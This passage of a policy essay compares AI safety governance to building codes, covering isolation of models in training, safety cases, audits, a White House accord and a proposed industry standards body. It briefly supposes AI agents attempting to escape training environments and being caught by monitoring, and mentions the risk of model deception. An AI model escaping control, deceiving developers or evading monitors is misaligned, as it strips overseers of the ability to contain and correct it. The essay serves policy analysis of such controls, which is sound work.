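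These are rules for the model, so rules can already be written for both the model and its surroundings. But no one can say how much following them reduces the risk of deception, in the way that an engineer can say what a stirrup adds. It is also largely unknown how much isolation reduces the risk from a capable agent. The main advantage of rules for the surroundings is that they can draw on computer security, an older field with a partial theory. For example, no agent, however clever, can send a message from a machine that has no connection of any kind.

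That advantage mostly disappears when the developer releases the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it cannot yet trust the models to behave. Once people start using a model, its own behaviour matters more. An assistant that books flights has to reach the internet, and more useful assistants need more access. A developer that publishes the weights no longer controls the model's surroundings at all. Under the EU Code, the duty to protect the weights from theft ends at that point.

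### Safety cases

Building codes also allow for designs that don't fit the ordinary rules. Under the International Building Code, an official can approve such a design if the designer shows that it will be at least as safe as one that follows the rules. Engineers use this route for many tall towers in Los Angeles and San Francisco. They simulate the building in a set of recorded earthquakes, typically eleven or more, and independent experts review the work. This is called performance-based design, because the designer shows how the building will perform instead of following the ordinary rules.

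The closest counterpart to a building code in AI is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator must identify the main hazards, show how it controls them, and get the regulator to accept the argument before starting work.

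A safety case for AI training might begin with the claim that agents in a training run will not reach outside systems. The developer would argue that no route out exists, and that monitoring would stop an agent that found one. The evidence might be a test in which other models made 3,000 attempts to escape and all failed. By the rule of three, up to one attempt in 1,000 might still succeed. If agents tried to escape in one out of every 1,000 tasks, a run of a million tasks could include about one escape, so the case also depends on the evidence for the monitoring. The developer would have to repeat the test as training makes the model more capable.

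In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of ability. Its guidelines cover training but not the use of finished models.

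According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI also wants the documentation to include staff dissents, an advance exercise in imagining how the run could go wrong, required approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a description of the remaining risks. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks this would be far better than current practice, but that even all these measures together would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of dangers, and wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if something stopped it.

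By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The company's advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A tall building's designers have to convince reviewers and a city official who do not work for them.

An outside reader matters because the people preparing a safety case can end up justifying what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Developers who have released many models without a disaster could easily make the same mistake.

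### Who would inspect

Several American states are looking for outside parties to check AI companies. Illinois's law on advanced AI, SB 315, provides for audits. An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework can find that the company broke its rules, but has no basis for saying the rules were too weak.

California legislators have proposed creating inspectors before there is a code. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified companies would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. That would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register could help exclude dishonest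 auditors, but it wouldn't establish what auditors should measure.

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports.

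The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's auditor might therefore spend months trying to break its safeguards while another's only reads the paperwork, and both companies could report a successful audit. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the Grenfell inquiry found that manufacturers manipulated fire tests when they controlled what was tested.

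Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body to write common rules, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Li Jia (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that SAFA would support testing by outsiders before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The organisers have not settled whether it would test models itself. They do not expect it to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, and some people in the industry fear that its rules could keep such competitors out.

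Boiler makers also helped write the boiler code, so the companies' involvement is not a decisive objection, but boiler users sat on that committee too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the companies' model is the private body that oversees American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join that body, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA would have neither mandatory membership nor federal supervision unless Congress acted.

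AI companies seem open to binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The accord that Trump and industry leaders signed includes the words "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The engineers' boiler code was also voluntary until states began to adopt it.
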